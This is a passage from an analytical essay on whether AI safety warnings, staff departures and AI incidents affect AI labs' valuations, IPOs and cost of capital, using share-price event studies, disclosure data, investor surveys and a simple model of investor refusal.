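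Altman said OpenAI needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders", and mentioned pausing at new levels of capability. A listed company can do this too, but its share price may drop the same day and shareholders may sue. OpenAI shelved a model a few weeks later, which suggests that he was at least partly sincere.

Anthropic's listing in November is evidence against the view that the safety debate alone made September a bad time to go public. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, and its head of alignment science had publicly agreed with him, so it had at least as much reason to wait as OpenAI. The safety debate probably ended any remaining chance of OpenAI listing in 2026, but valuation, markets and the state of its accounts had already made that chance small.

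"Ill-advised moment" could also mean that Altman expected public investors to pay less while so many people were discussing extinction. If so, the company delayed its IPO to avoid selling at a discount, which can't be measured because the sale didn't happen. The $1.2 trillion offer suggests that the discount wouldn't have been very large, at least among private investors.

The cost of waiting is easier to estimate. Amazon will pay $35 billion of its investment only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). That $35 billion is more than three times what the autumn round had raised by December. Borrowing it for six months at 10% a year would cost about $1.75 billion, if OpenAI could find lenders at that rate.

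OpenAI needs the money soon. The Information reported that it was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026, or $3.75 billion a month. At that rate, $11 billion would last less than three months. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres exceed $665 billion. In September, a person familiar with the talks said a new round could let OpenAI postpone its IPO by one or two quarters. The smaller $11 billion round gives it less time, and OpenAI now plans to list in the first half of 2027.

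OpenAI may also have to list at a lower price. If it sold $30 billion of shares at a pre-money valuation of $1 trillion instead of $1.25 trillion, existing owners would give up 2.9% of the company instead of 2.3%, a difference worth about $6 billion. But waiting has already helped OpenAI once. In June Altman was reportedly holding out for a $1 trillion valuation, and three months later investors offered more.

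### Why investors might shrug

A warning that a lab is building something dangerously powerful implies that its technology is powerful. If investors think a lab has a 20% chance of creating a system that would make it worth $4 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worth $500 billion, they should value it at $1.2 trillion (20% of $4 trillion plus 80% of $500 billion).

Now a researcher resigns, saying that the lab is close to creating this system and that the system could kill everyone. Investors raise the chance of success to 25%, but also see a 10% chance that success would end in catastrophe and leave them with nothing. The lab is now worth $1.275 trillion, 6% more than before the warning. Its value would fall below the earlier level only if investors put the chance of catastrophe above 17.5%.

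Even the 17.5% threshold is too low for extinction, because an investor who sells her shares and buys government bonds is no safer. The bonds would be worthless too, so she should compare the two investments only in futures where money is still of some use. In this example, that raises the threshold to 25%. An investor can therefore rationally believe Hubinger's estimate and still buy shares in the lab. A disaster that people survive is different, because lawsuits and regulation could ruin the lab while the bonds kept their value.

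Most investors look only a few years ahead. OpenAI has told them to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026, and one researcher's resignation barely changes that forecast. Fears about AI were not new either. Amodei had said in 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI, and Anthropic's valuation had more than quintupled since then.

### What the departures could still cost

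Employees know things that investors don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. Their warnings are more credible if they risk losing something by speaking out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said he had been prepared to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company. Coxon quit two months before Anthropic's IPO, but the terms of his departure are not public.

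The warnings of September 2026 also had implications for revenue. A lab with no plan for controlling its future models may have to delay or withhold some of them, losing revenue well before any catastrophe. An investor who took Hubinger's statement seriously had reason to expect delays, and OpenAI shelved its model within three weeks. Such a warning should lower a lab's value somewhat if it reveals problems that investors hadn't already allowed for.

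Losing researchers can cost a lab more money than anything they say when they leave. Sutskever founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within four months of his departure from OpenAI, and Leike joined Anthropic. The threatened walkout at OpenAI in 2023 shows how much investors fear losing the whole staff, but one person leaving rarely matters that much to a company with thousands of employees.

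OpenAI's most expensive departure was probably an earlier one. Amodei and several colleagues left around the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with how OpenAI was handling safety, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic has since taken much of the business market from OpenAI, and in November 2026 it went public at a higher valuation than OpenAI could get privately. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the Financial Times. The founders might have started a company anyway, and OpenAI's own choices account for some of the business it has lost. But if even a small part of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion would otherwise have belonged to OpenAI, the departure cost OpenAI's owners far more than the missing $19 billion of the autumn round, although the loss took years to become visible.

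## What prospectuses and share prices show since AI labs listed

SpaceX listed in June 2026 and Anthropic in November. Their share prices so far give no clear sign that safety scandals raise a lab's cost of capital, though a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% on the day that staff fears about its unreleased models became public. They rose 15.9% three trading days later, when the company delayed training its next model to make it safer. Too much else happened on both days to attribute either move to the safety news. Anthropic's IPO price is better evidence because the company raised money at that price, and investors paid more than the range it had first proposed.

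### Warnings in the filings

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Few companies warn investors that their technology could threaten humanity, but US law gives a company good reason to list every serious risk it can think of. It must disclose any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A warning is easy to include and protects the company if something goes wrong.

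Warnings also become less informative when most companies give them. The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?*. Companies that warned of hacking risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later. That link weakened after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, issued guidance in 2011 and companies began to mention the risk whether or not they were especially exposed.

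Investors could read Anthropic's warning before they bought shares in the IPO, and Amodei had been saying similar things for years, so the IPO price already included whatever discount they thought the danger justified. Later news should move the share price only if it goes beyond what investors already knew.

Regulators can penalize a company for telling investors that something might happen when it already has. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the SEC $100 million for saying that someone might misuse its users' data when it knew that a developer already had. The payment was about 0.02% of Facebook's market value. A lab that hid a known safety problem from its shareholders could lose much more, because hiding it would resemble the false accounting that has done the most damage to companies' reputations.

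### What companies disclose about AI incidents

*Whose Risks Count?* tests whether the harms AI systems cause appear in their makers' filings. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into the same 24 kinds of risk, and people checked samples of the results.

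A match means that the company had disclosed that kind of risk, which is an easy standard to meet. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the annual reports of Google's parent, Alphabet, covered that kind of risk both before and after the incident. The same month, changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, and neither report mentioned that kind of risk.

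For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after:

| When the company disclosed that kind of risk | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. This resembles the pattern in other industries, where companies pay little for harming third parties.

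However, the study can't show that the harms companies left out cost them little, because the researchers saw only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. A kind of harm that a company never mentioned may have cost it nothing, or may have cost it money that it didn't disclose.

The more telling result is that incidents rarely changed a filing. Only 23 of the 1,901 led a company to add something specific about the technology or the harm involved, and companies reported just 33 themselves. If incidents often damaged companies' finances, their lawyers should have rewritten more of these passages. But five very large companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents, and a loss that is trivial for Alphabet could be serious for a lab.

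Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents because it had long warned about accidents involving its driver-assistance features. Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly did not disclose the risk of people relying on chatbots unsafely, even though that category is the closest to the chatbot-linked deaths. They may have considered the lawsuits too small to matter to shareholders, as Alphabet's bond buyers apparently did.

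The AI labs themselves are mostly missing from the study's data. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it is private and files no such reports. Anthropic listed after the data ended.

### The price investors paid

Anthropic set its IPO price at $83 on 18 November 2026, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The proposed range was $70 to $78, according to an AOL report summarised in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The company raised $93.5 billion, the most in any IPO, according to Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives $81.3 billion, the amount before the banks running the sale used their option to buy 15% more shares. Anthropic also raised $26 billion in a private placement.

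By then, investors had already had warnings from the prospectus and September's resignation. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had also declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Technology shares were also falling. Investors still paid 6% more than the top of the proposed range, at a valuation more than 40% above June's even after subtracting the new money.

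This is stronger evidence than xAI's rounds, because Anthropic set the price after the warnings and sold to investors who did not sell it chips or share its chief executive. Banks often propose a low range to attract interest, so the price might still have been higher without the warnings. If the warnings lowered the price by 5%, Anthropic raised about $5 billion less than it could have for the same shares.

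If investors demand a discount before they will buy a risky new share, its price should jump on the first day of trading. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50, 34% above the IPO price, and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At the closing price, the same shares would have raised $16 billion more, but a 17% rise is close to the first-day average of nearly a fifth for US IPOs since 1980. Within a week Anthropic's shares were trading below $83, so the banks can't have set the price much too low.

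### Closing prices and market values

Reports of Anthropic's share price since then differ, sometimes by several dollars for the same day. The table gives the closing prices that are consistent with each other. Those marked "about" are calculated from a later price and its reported percentage change.

| Trading days | Close | Change | Nasdaq Composite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17.1% on the IPO price | −2.3% |
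| 20 and 23 November | About $87.60 | −9.8% over two days | +0.9% over two days |
| 24 November | $81.91 | −6.5% | −1.5% |
| 25 November | About $82.80 | +1.1% | – |
| 27 November | About $91.90 | +11.0% | – |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | +1.5% |
| 1 and 2 December | About $111.80 | +5.0% over two days | – |
| 3 December | About $121 | +8.3% | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from articles that report an intraday price as the close. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) gives a close of $102.32 for 30 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) gives a close of $119.68 for 3 December, but both appeared shortly after 1 p.m. in New York, about three hours before trading ended. 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) reported a record close on 3 December, up 8.3%. The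 next morning, 钛媒体's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* put the shares at $114.44, down 5.45%, which implies a 3 December close of about $121.

Market values differ by much more because shares can be counted in two ways. About 13.2 billion shares exist already. The fully diluted count, about 18.1 billion, also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to staff who hold options.

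| Price | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $1.47tn | $2.02tn |
| $83 (IPO) | $1.10tn | $1.50tn |
| $75.61 (low on 24 November) | $1.00tn | $1.37tn |
| $121 (close on 3 December) | $1.60tn | $2.19tn |

Mixing the two share counts makes the fall in Anthropic's value look far worse than it was. The share price fell by 32% in four trading days, from the first trade to a brief low on 24 November. But the company appears to have lost half its value if its $2 trillion valuation at the first trade, which uses the larger count, is compared with its valuation of less than $1 trillion at the low, which uses the smaller one. Nolan similarly puts the company at $1.76 trillion at the first close and "closer to" $1 trillion by 28 November, when the shares had lost only about 5%.

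### The day of the staff warnings

At 5:45 a.m. New York time on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some of the sources wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

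Investors had a practical reason to care, because a lab earns much less from a model it can't release and has already paid to train it. If investors discount future profits at 12% a year, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by a year would lower its value by about 11%. A 5% fall would therefore make sense if investors came to expect an extra delay of about five months.

Anthropic's shares fell 6.5% that day. How much of that the wider market explains depends on the comparison:

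| Comparison | Its change | Anthropic's change beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | −0.5% | −6.0% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −1.5% | −5.0% |
| The same, if Anthropic moves 1.5 times as much | −2.2% | −4.3% |
| Technology companies in the S&P 500 | Nearly −3% | About −3.5% |
| CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips | Nearly −12% | About +5.5% |

The market figures come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026). Against the Nasdaq, the usual benchmark for a technology company, the abnormal return is −4% to −5%, or roughly $50 billion to $60 billion in market value, counting only existing shares.

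An event study also has to estimate how much the share normally moves for no obvious reason. Researchers usually use a hundred or more earlier trading days for this, but Anthropic had only three closing prices before 24 November, which give two daily returns. The first-day jump from $83 doesn't count because Anthropic and its banks chose that price. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so it leaves no unexplained movement to measure.

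The fall looks unremarkable given the shares' short trading history. Anthropic's shares had lagged the Nasdaq by nearly 11 percentage points over the two previous trading days, or more than 5 points a day, and on the 24th they lagged it by 5 points again. Without the staff warnings, the fall would have looked like a continuation of that slide. The shares also rose more than 10% on two of the next three trading days, so a 5% move is well within the noise by that measure too.

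Investors also had plenty of other reasons to sell. The Nasdaq had dropped 1,261 points on Friday the 20th (Venema, 2026, *Nasdaq Dives 1,261 Points as Anthropic, AI Stocks Sink*). It rebounded on Monday after Nvidia, the chip maker, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive and its shares rose 31%. Nvidia fell 6% on Tuesday, when investors were also expecting new tariffs. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reported that day that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, had each sold more than $280 million of shares in the IPO. Their sales made up only about 0.6% of the offering, but investors tend to dislike it when founders sell.

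None of the analysts quoted that day blamed the staff warnings. According to Dina, one said the IPO had probably been overpriced. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) called the cause "not immediately clear".

The timing is consistent with the warnings having caused the fall. By 6:27 a.m., 42 minutes after the news came out, the shares were down 5.8% in premarket trading, almost as much as at the close. The most useful missing evidence is the share price just before 5:45. If the shares had already lost 5% by then, the warnings can't explain much of the fall, but if they dropped in the minutes afterwards, the warnings become the most likely cause.

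CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, so Anthropic did well by comparison. But if investors believed that labs might stop training new models, they would expect less demand for rented chips, and CoreWeave's shares would fall for the same reason as Anthropic's. Comparing Anthropic with other AI shares could therefore subtract part of the effect being measured.

Even if the warnings caused the whole fall, they did not make fundraising more expensive for Anthropic that day, because the company had already collected its $93.5 billion. A lower share price hurts the company when it next sells shares or has to give staff more of them to make up the same pay, but the price was back above $83 within two trading days.

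### The day of the training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. The company might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. It was also moving more than 100 people from building models to safety and security work. According to Nolan, Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. They closed up 15.9%, about 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq.

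By the method used for 24 November, investors seem to have rewarded caution with a gain nearly three times the size of the supposed penalty for danger. Investors who care a great deal about safety could have caused both price moves, marking Anthropic down when its staff raised safety concerns and up when management responded.

The rise is far too large for that explanation. On the same assumptions as before, delaying all of Anthropic's profits by six weeks should lower its value by 1.3%, or about $20 billion. For the shares to rise 14%, investors would have to think that the delay prevented losses worth more than a seventh of the company. Six weeks of extra work seems unlikely to prevent losses that large, though investors may also have liked Amodei's proposals for regulation. He wants Congress to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much more powerful model to help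 build the next one. Such a rule could slow Anthropic's rivals too.

Other news probably mattered more. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, and investors were expecting an announcement, according to a New York Post report cited by AiSeek. Index funds were also buying, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its widely tracked indexes as of that day's close. Such funds usually buy as near to the close as they can. The shares rose about 4% between the early afternoon and the close, which is consistent with such buying. They had also risen 11% on the previous trading day, before anyone outside the company was known to have heard of the delay.

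The rise in Anthropic's shares on the 30th therefore can't show that safety benefits a lab financially. It does count against the fear that investors will severely punish a listed lab for slowing down. Anthropic decided to slow down less than two weeks after listing. Altman had cited the need for such decisions as a reason to keep OpenAI private.

Anthropic's shares kept rising, and by their record close on 3 December they stood 48% above their close on the day of the staff warnings. Any lasting penalty was small compared with whatever else was lifting the price, including the prospect of more buying by index funds when Anthropic joins the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. If excitement about code-breaking drove part of the rise, investors were paying more for Anthropic because its models had become more dangerous. They may also have been paying more because of the unreleased models that frightened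 its staff.

### SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

SpaceX has been listed for longer, but its share price is a poor measure of how investors react to Grok's behaviour. The antisemitic posts and the sexualised images both came before the IPO, so buyers had already allowed for them in the $135 price. The effect of a new scandal would also be hard to detect. If it erased a tenth of the $250 billion at which SpaceX bought xAI, the $25 billion loss would be 1.4% of SpaceX's value at the IPO, well within an ordinary day's movement for a newly listed technology company.

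SpaceX is more useful as a check on how new shares behave. According to Dina, its shares fell below the IPO price after about a month. Facebook's did so on their second trading day in 2012, and Anthropic's on their fourth. Very large IPOs often disappoint early buyers, whether or not anyone has warned about safety.

Established companies have years of daily prices, so a large abnormal return stands out. Three well-known embarrassments at Alphabet and Meta produced very different reactions:

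| Event | Share price that day | Nasdaq that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's chatbot Bard makes an error in an advert, 8 February 2023 | −7.7% | −1.7% |
| Criticism of Gemini's images of people, 26 February 2024 | −4.4% | −0.1% |
| Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children, 14 August 2025 | +0.3% | 0.0% |

The order is almost the reverse of a ranking by harm. Bard had wrongly credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, which hurt nobody. But Microsoft had announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine the day before, and investors feared that Google was falling behind in search, which earned most of its money.

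Gemini had produced historically absurd pictures, including racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Google stopped it from generating images of people on Thursday 22 February, but Alphabet's shares did not fall until the following Monday. The delay makes it less certain that the images caused the fall, but the market was flat that Monday and Alphabet lost almost $80 billion in value. Many critics said that Google could not be trusted to give straight answers, which is a serious charge against a search engine. The shares had recovered by 18 March, when they jumped on reports that Apple might license Gemini.

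In the gravest case, journalists reported that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's shares rose slightly that day and the next, then fell about 2% on each of the following two trading days, after a US senator opened an investigation. Over the four days, Meta fell just under 4% and the Nasdaq just under 2%. Depending on the window, the reports cost Meta either nothing or around $40 billion in market value. The shorter window is usually more reliable, but it leaves out the investigation, which is the part that might lead to new costs. As with Cambridge Analytica, advertisers stayed, and the people at risk were users who paid Meta nothing.

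Three famous cases suggest that investors respond more to doubts about whether a product can compete than to evidence that it is harmful, unless the harm threatens revenue. These cases can't establish a general rule.

### Averaging over many incidents

Jiang, Neyland, Wang and Zhang (2026), cited in *Whose Risks Count?*, found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. A warning in a filing may make the later incident less surprising. But company size could also explain the result, because eight companies account for 87% of the incidents whose risk type was disclosed, and one incident matters little to companies as large as Alphabet and Meta, whether or not they had disclosed the risk.

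The 1,901 matched incidents would be enough to detect very small effects. If the incidents are independent and a large company's unexplained daily moves are typically 2%, their average would be accurate to within about 0.1 percentage points. For a company worth $3 trillion, 0.1% is $3 billion.

In practice, the incidents are far from independent. In the first half of 2026, there were nearly 100 matched incidents a quarter. If the five largest companies had their usual share, each had about one a week, so a five-day window around one incident would often contain another. Also, for 865 of the incidents, the researchers had only the date under which a database lists the incident, not the day the harm began, and investors may have found out on a different day from both.

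Averaging also gives a misleading image in a search result the same weight as a death. Most recorded incidents are minor, so the average could be close to zero even if a few were very expensive. A more useful study would separate incidents that harmed paying customers from those that harmed other people, and would include smaller companies, where a lawsuit or a lost customer has a noticeable effect on the business.

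## Whether investors refuse to fund labs over safety, and what refusal would cost

Anthropic's IPO showed that enough investors would buy shares in a company that warned of existential risk. It doesn't show how many others stayed away, or whether the price would have been higher if they hadn't. In surveys, many investors say they worry about harm from AI, but there is no well-documented case of a large investor turning down OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI because it thought their AI was dangerous. In a simple model, a lab's shares would lose about 3% of their value if a fifth of investors refused to fund it. The loss would be smaller if the remaining investors could easily offset the extra risk, and larger if only a few investors were rich enough to fund the lab.

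### What investors say they worry about

Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, surveyed 56 venture investors with two partner organisations between September 2025 and February 2026. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that 73% believed companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. According to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*, 84% were concerned that AI could disempower the people who use it. Both summaries paraphrase the survey questions, and "responsible AI" can mean anything from data privacy to preventing catastrophe.

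The sample probably leans towards investors who already care, because Reframe Venture asked for volunteers in its own newsletter. It hoped for 100, and even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Most of these investors had done little about their concerns. Fewer than half included responsible AI in the checks they make before investing, according to UK Private Capital (2026), and only 14%, or about eight people, rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good. Amnesty International's *Venture capital firms funding generative artificial intelligence ignoring duty* (2023) found that only one of 12 leading venture firms and start-up accelerators said it looked into human rights before investing.

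The pension funds and other institutions that supply venture firms with money gave similar answers. Fehlinger (2025) reports in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* that 75% saw failure to address the harms of data and AI as a significant long-term investment risk. The researchers interviewed 26 large institutions, according to ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs*. Only 19% felt they had enough expertise to act on the risk, so the institutions tended to rely on the venture firms' judgement.

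ISS, which advises institutions on how to vote their shares, has a larger sample and published its wording. ISS's *2025 Global Benchmark Policy Survey Summary of Results* (2025) covers 165 investors and 83 other respondents, who answered in July and August 2025. ISS asked whether it was appropriate yet to expect a company that uses AI significantly to follow a global framework for assessing AI risks. Among investors, 58% chose "probably timely for most companies", while 84% of the other respondents called it premature, as Dunshee (2025) reports in *ISS Policy Survey Results*. So investors want companies to do more than companies themselves want to do. But the question was about companies that use AI, and wanting a company to follow a framework doesn't mean an investor would refuse to own its shares.

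General surveys of investors barely cover safety. In June, the European Investment Fund (EIF, 2026) asked 538 managers of venture and private equity funds which of six tensions "best reflects your current concern about AI as an investment theme". The risk that a few global winners would take most of the returns was chosen by 47%, and regulatory uncertainty by 8%. Safety wasn't one of the six options, so we can't know from the survey how many managers would have chosen it.

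In November 2026, two months after Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Bank of America asked fund managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. An AI bubble came first with 34%, up from 23% in October, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026). The debts of cloud companies and a disorderly rise in bond yields came next. The managers had also acted on their financial worries by cutting back on technology stock. The share holding more of it than their benchmark, minus the share holding less, fell from 37% to 12% in a month, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026).

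Even financial worries don't always stop people from investing. In the EIF survey, 86% of respondents thought AI assets were overvalued worldwide, yet 70% expected to increase their own AI investments over the next two to three years. This was partly because they considered European companies more reasonably priced.

In a PitchBook survey of 111 venture investors at a technology conference, 63.1% said they would not invest if there would be a negative environmental impact. If investors acted on that answer, any company whose data centres use a lot of power would struggle to raise venture money. Investors give up nothing by rejecting a hypothetical company, so I would expect answers to a similar question about AI safety to exaggerate refusals too.

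### Investors who declined

AkademikerPension, a Danish pension fund with about $25 billion, provided the clearest public example of an investor excluding a company that owns an AI lab when it put SpaceX, xAI's owner, on its exclusion list before the June 2026 IPO. The fund thought SpaceX was worth $1 trillion at most, while the expected market valuation was at least $1.8 trillion, according to European Pensions' *Denmark's AkademikerPension excludes SpaceX ahead of Nasdaq debut*. It also complained that SpaceX was offering investors an "unprecedentedly low risk premium", The Edge Singapore reported.

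The fund would have blacklisted SpaceX even at a lower valuation because of Musk's extensive control over the company, according to Outlook Business. That objection overlaps with safety, since nobody can overrule an owner who ignores a dangerous product, but the fund's stated concern was how Musk runs the company rather than Grok's behavior.

North Carolina's $200 billion pension fund also skipped SpaceX's IPO. The state treasurer saw little room for the price to rise, and the fund was focusing on other AI investments, according to *North Carolina Pension Fund Avoids SpaceX IPO Amid Valuation Concerns* (Miller, 2026).

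Some investors complain without leaving. Pension funds wrote letters objecting to SpaceX's governance, as large investors had done before the social media company Snap sold non-voting shares in 2017. Liberman concludes in *Pensions in Space* that the letters made no difference either time. Shareholders can also vote for change. In 2024, more than a third of the votes at Apple and 43% at Netflix backed proposals for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. Neither proposal passed, and the investors who voted for them still owned their shares.

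The lack of known refusals over safety is only weak evidence that there were none, because refusals rarely become public. Those at Character.AI came out only through its bankruptcy. Still, the investors who explained why they turned down xAI's debt or held back from OpenAI's autumn round gave financial reasons.

### How analysts treat safety

By 1 December 2026, at least a dozen analysts rated Anthropic's shares a buy, three were neutral and none advised selling, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026). Analysts seldom tell clients to sell any company, so the absence of sell ratings means less than it seems.

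Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called Anthropic a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears", then set a price target 13% above the market price. Ygal Arounian of Wedbush, another investment firm, expected the delay in training Anthropic's next model to have no material effect on revenue unless it grew longer. He thought investors already allowed for short delays because of the company's record.

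In September Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson similarly doubted that investors would mind the labs' calls for a slowdown, since the companies weren't promising to stop buying computing power or training models (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). AI shares around the world did fall on the Monday after Amodei's essay, but Randall attributes this to fear of slower development rather than of the technology.

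These analysts care about safety when it affects growth. That makes sense if investors would price Anthropic on measures such as annualised revenue instead of estimating its long-run value, as Damodaran (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO Arrives*. A danger that hasn't yet reduced the company's sales doesn't affect a price set that way.

### A model of refusal

Suppose a share will pay an uncertain amount next year, m on average, and costs p today. Leave interest aside. Investors buy more shares if the expected gain (m − p) is larger and fewer if the risk is greater. In the standard model, each investor buys

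(m − p)/(av)

shares, where v is the variance of the payoff, a measure of its risk, and a is how much the investor dislikes risk. If there are N equally wealthy investors and S shares, somebody has to own every share, so N(m − p)/(av) = S. Rearranging gives

m − p = avS/N

The risk discount is the amount by which the price falls short of the expected payoff. If a share q of the N investors refuse to buy, the remaining (1 − q)N must each hold more of the risk, so the discount grows by a factor of 1/(1 − q).

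With an expected payoff of 100 and an initial discount of 10, the results are:

| Investors who refuse | Discount | Price | Expected return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 90 | 11.1% |
| 10% | 11.1 | 88.9 | 12.5% |
| 20% | 12.5 | 87.5 | 14.3% |
| 50% | 20 | 80 | 25% |
| 80% | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The expected payoff stays the same, so the whole fall in price comes from a higher cost of capital, meaning the return investors require. The first refusals lower the price least. It drops by 1.1 when the first 10% of investors refuse, but by 5 when the share refusing rises from 50% to 60%.

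If 20% of investors refuse to buy a company's shares, the share price falls by 2.8%. At that discount, Anthropic would have raised $2.6 billion less in its IPO. If half of investors had refused, the price would have been 11% lower and Anthropic would have raised about $10 billion less.

The known exclusions are far too small to have such an effect. AkademikerPension and North Carolina's fund together have about $225 billion, roughly 0.2% of a world stock market worth well over $100 trillion. With q at 0.2%, the discount rises only from 10 to 10.02. If 84% of all investors refused, matching the share of venture investors who worried about disempowerment, the price would fall to 37.5. Refusal on anything like that scale is hard to believe in 2026, when labs were selling shares at record valuations.

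### Why the real effect could be smaller or larger

In the model, the remaining investors bear all the extra risk. In practice, they can offset some of it by selling similar shares, such as those of chip makers or other AI companies, to the investors who refuse to own the lab. Only the risk specific to the lab becomes more concentrated. Suppose this risk accounts for 3 of the 10 points of discount. If 20% of investors refuse, the 3 points become 3.75 and the price falls only from 90 to 89.25. If half refuse, it falls to 87 instead of 80.

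Refusals may also have no visible effect on an oversubscribed round. If investors offer $40 billion for a $20 billion round, those offering half the money can withdraw without forcing the lab to lower its price. xAI may have been in this position in January 2026, when it raised more than it had aimed for. The refusals would still have a cost, because the lab could have asked for more if those investors had stayed in. OpenAI did not have excess demand in the autumn, so every investor who declined left it further from its target.

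The effect could be much larger if few investors can afford to take part. In the first quarter of 2026, five companies received $195.6 billion of US venture investment, according to the *Q1 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Five venture firms raised 73.1% of the new money committed to such firms. When there are few investors, each already holds a lot of the risk, so the discount is large before anyone refuses. If the discount starts at 30 instead of 10, a refusal by 20% of investors lowers the price from 70 to 62.5, a fall of nearly 11%.

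The largest investors also affect fundraising far more than small ones do. Amazon alone promised 41% of the money in OpenAI's early 2026 round, and a survey of small venture firms can't show what Amazon would do.

After a lab goes public, index funds have to buy its shares regardless of its safety record. This guarantees some demand, but index funds don't buy extra shares when other investors refuse. Suppose half of all investors are index funds and 20% refuse. The remaining 30% must hold the half of the shares that index funds don't own, so each must hold 1.67 times as many as before. The discount rises to 16.7 and the price falls to 83.3, compared with 87.5 in the table.

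### Tobacco, pollution and divestment

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001) used a model of this kind to ask when a boycott would make polluting companies clean up. In their model, a company reforms if the boycott raises its cost of capital enough to outweigh the cost of reform. With realistic numbers, more than 20% of investors had to boycott polluters before any company would change. At the time, green investors controlled at most 10% of invested money.

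Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) looked for the effect in the share prices of alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions owned about 23% of a typical company in these industries, compared with 28% of similar companies elsewhere. From 1965 to 2006 the shunned shares returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable ones, which suggests that they had been cheap. A similar increase in an AI lab's discount rate, from 12% to 15%, would cut its value from $200 billion to $125 billion under the first section's formula.

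Refusal probably doesn't explain all of the 3% extra return. Institutions owned about 18% less of these companies than of others. If 18% of all investors had refused, a normal risk premium of 6% would rise to 7.3% in the simple model, an increase of only 1.3 points. Hong and Kacperczyk give lawsuits as another reason investors wanted higher returns, and tobacco companies faced enormous ones. Blitz and Fabozzi (2017) found that the extra return disappeared after they accounted for the companies' profitability and investment.

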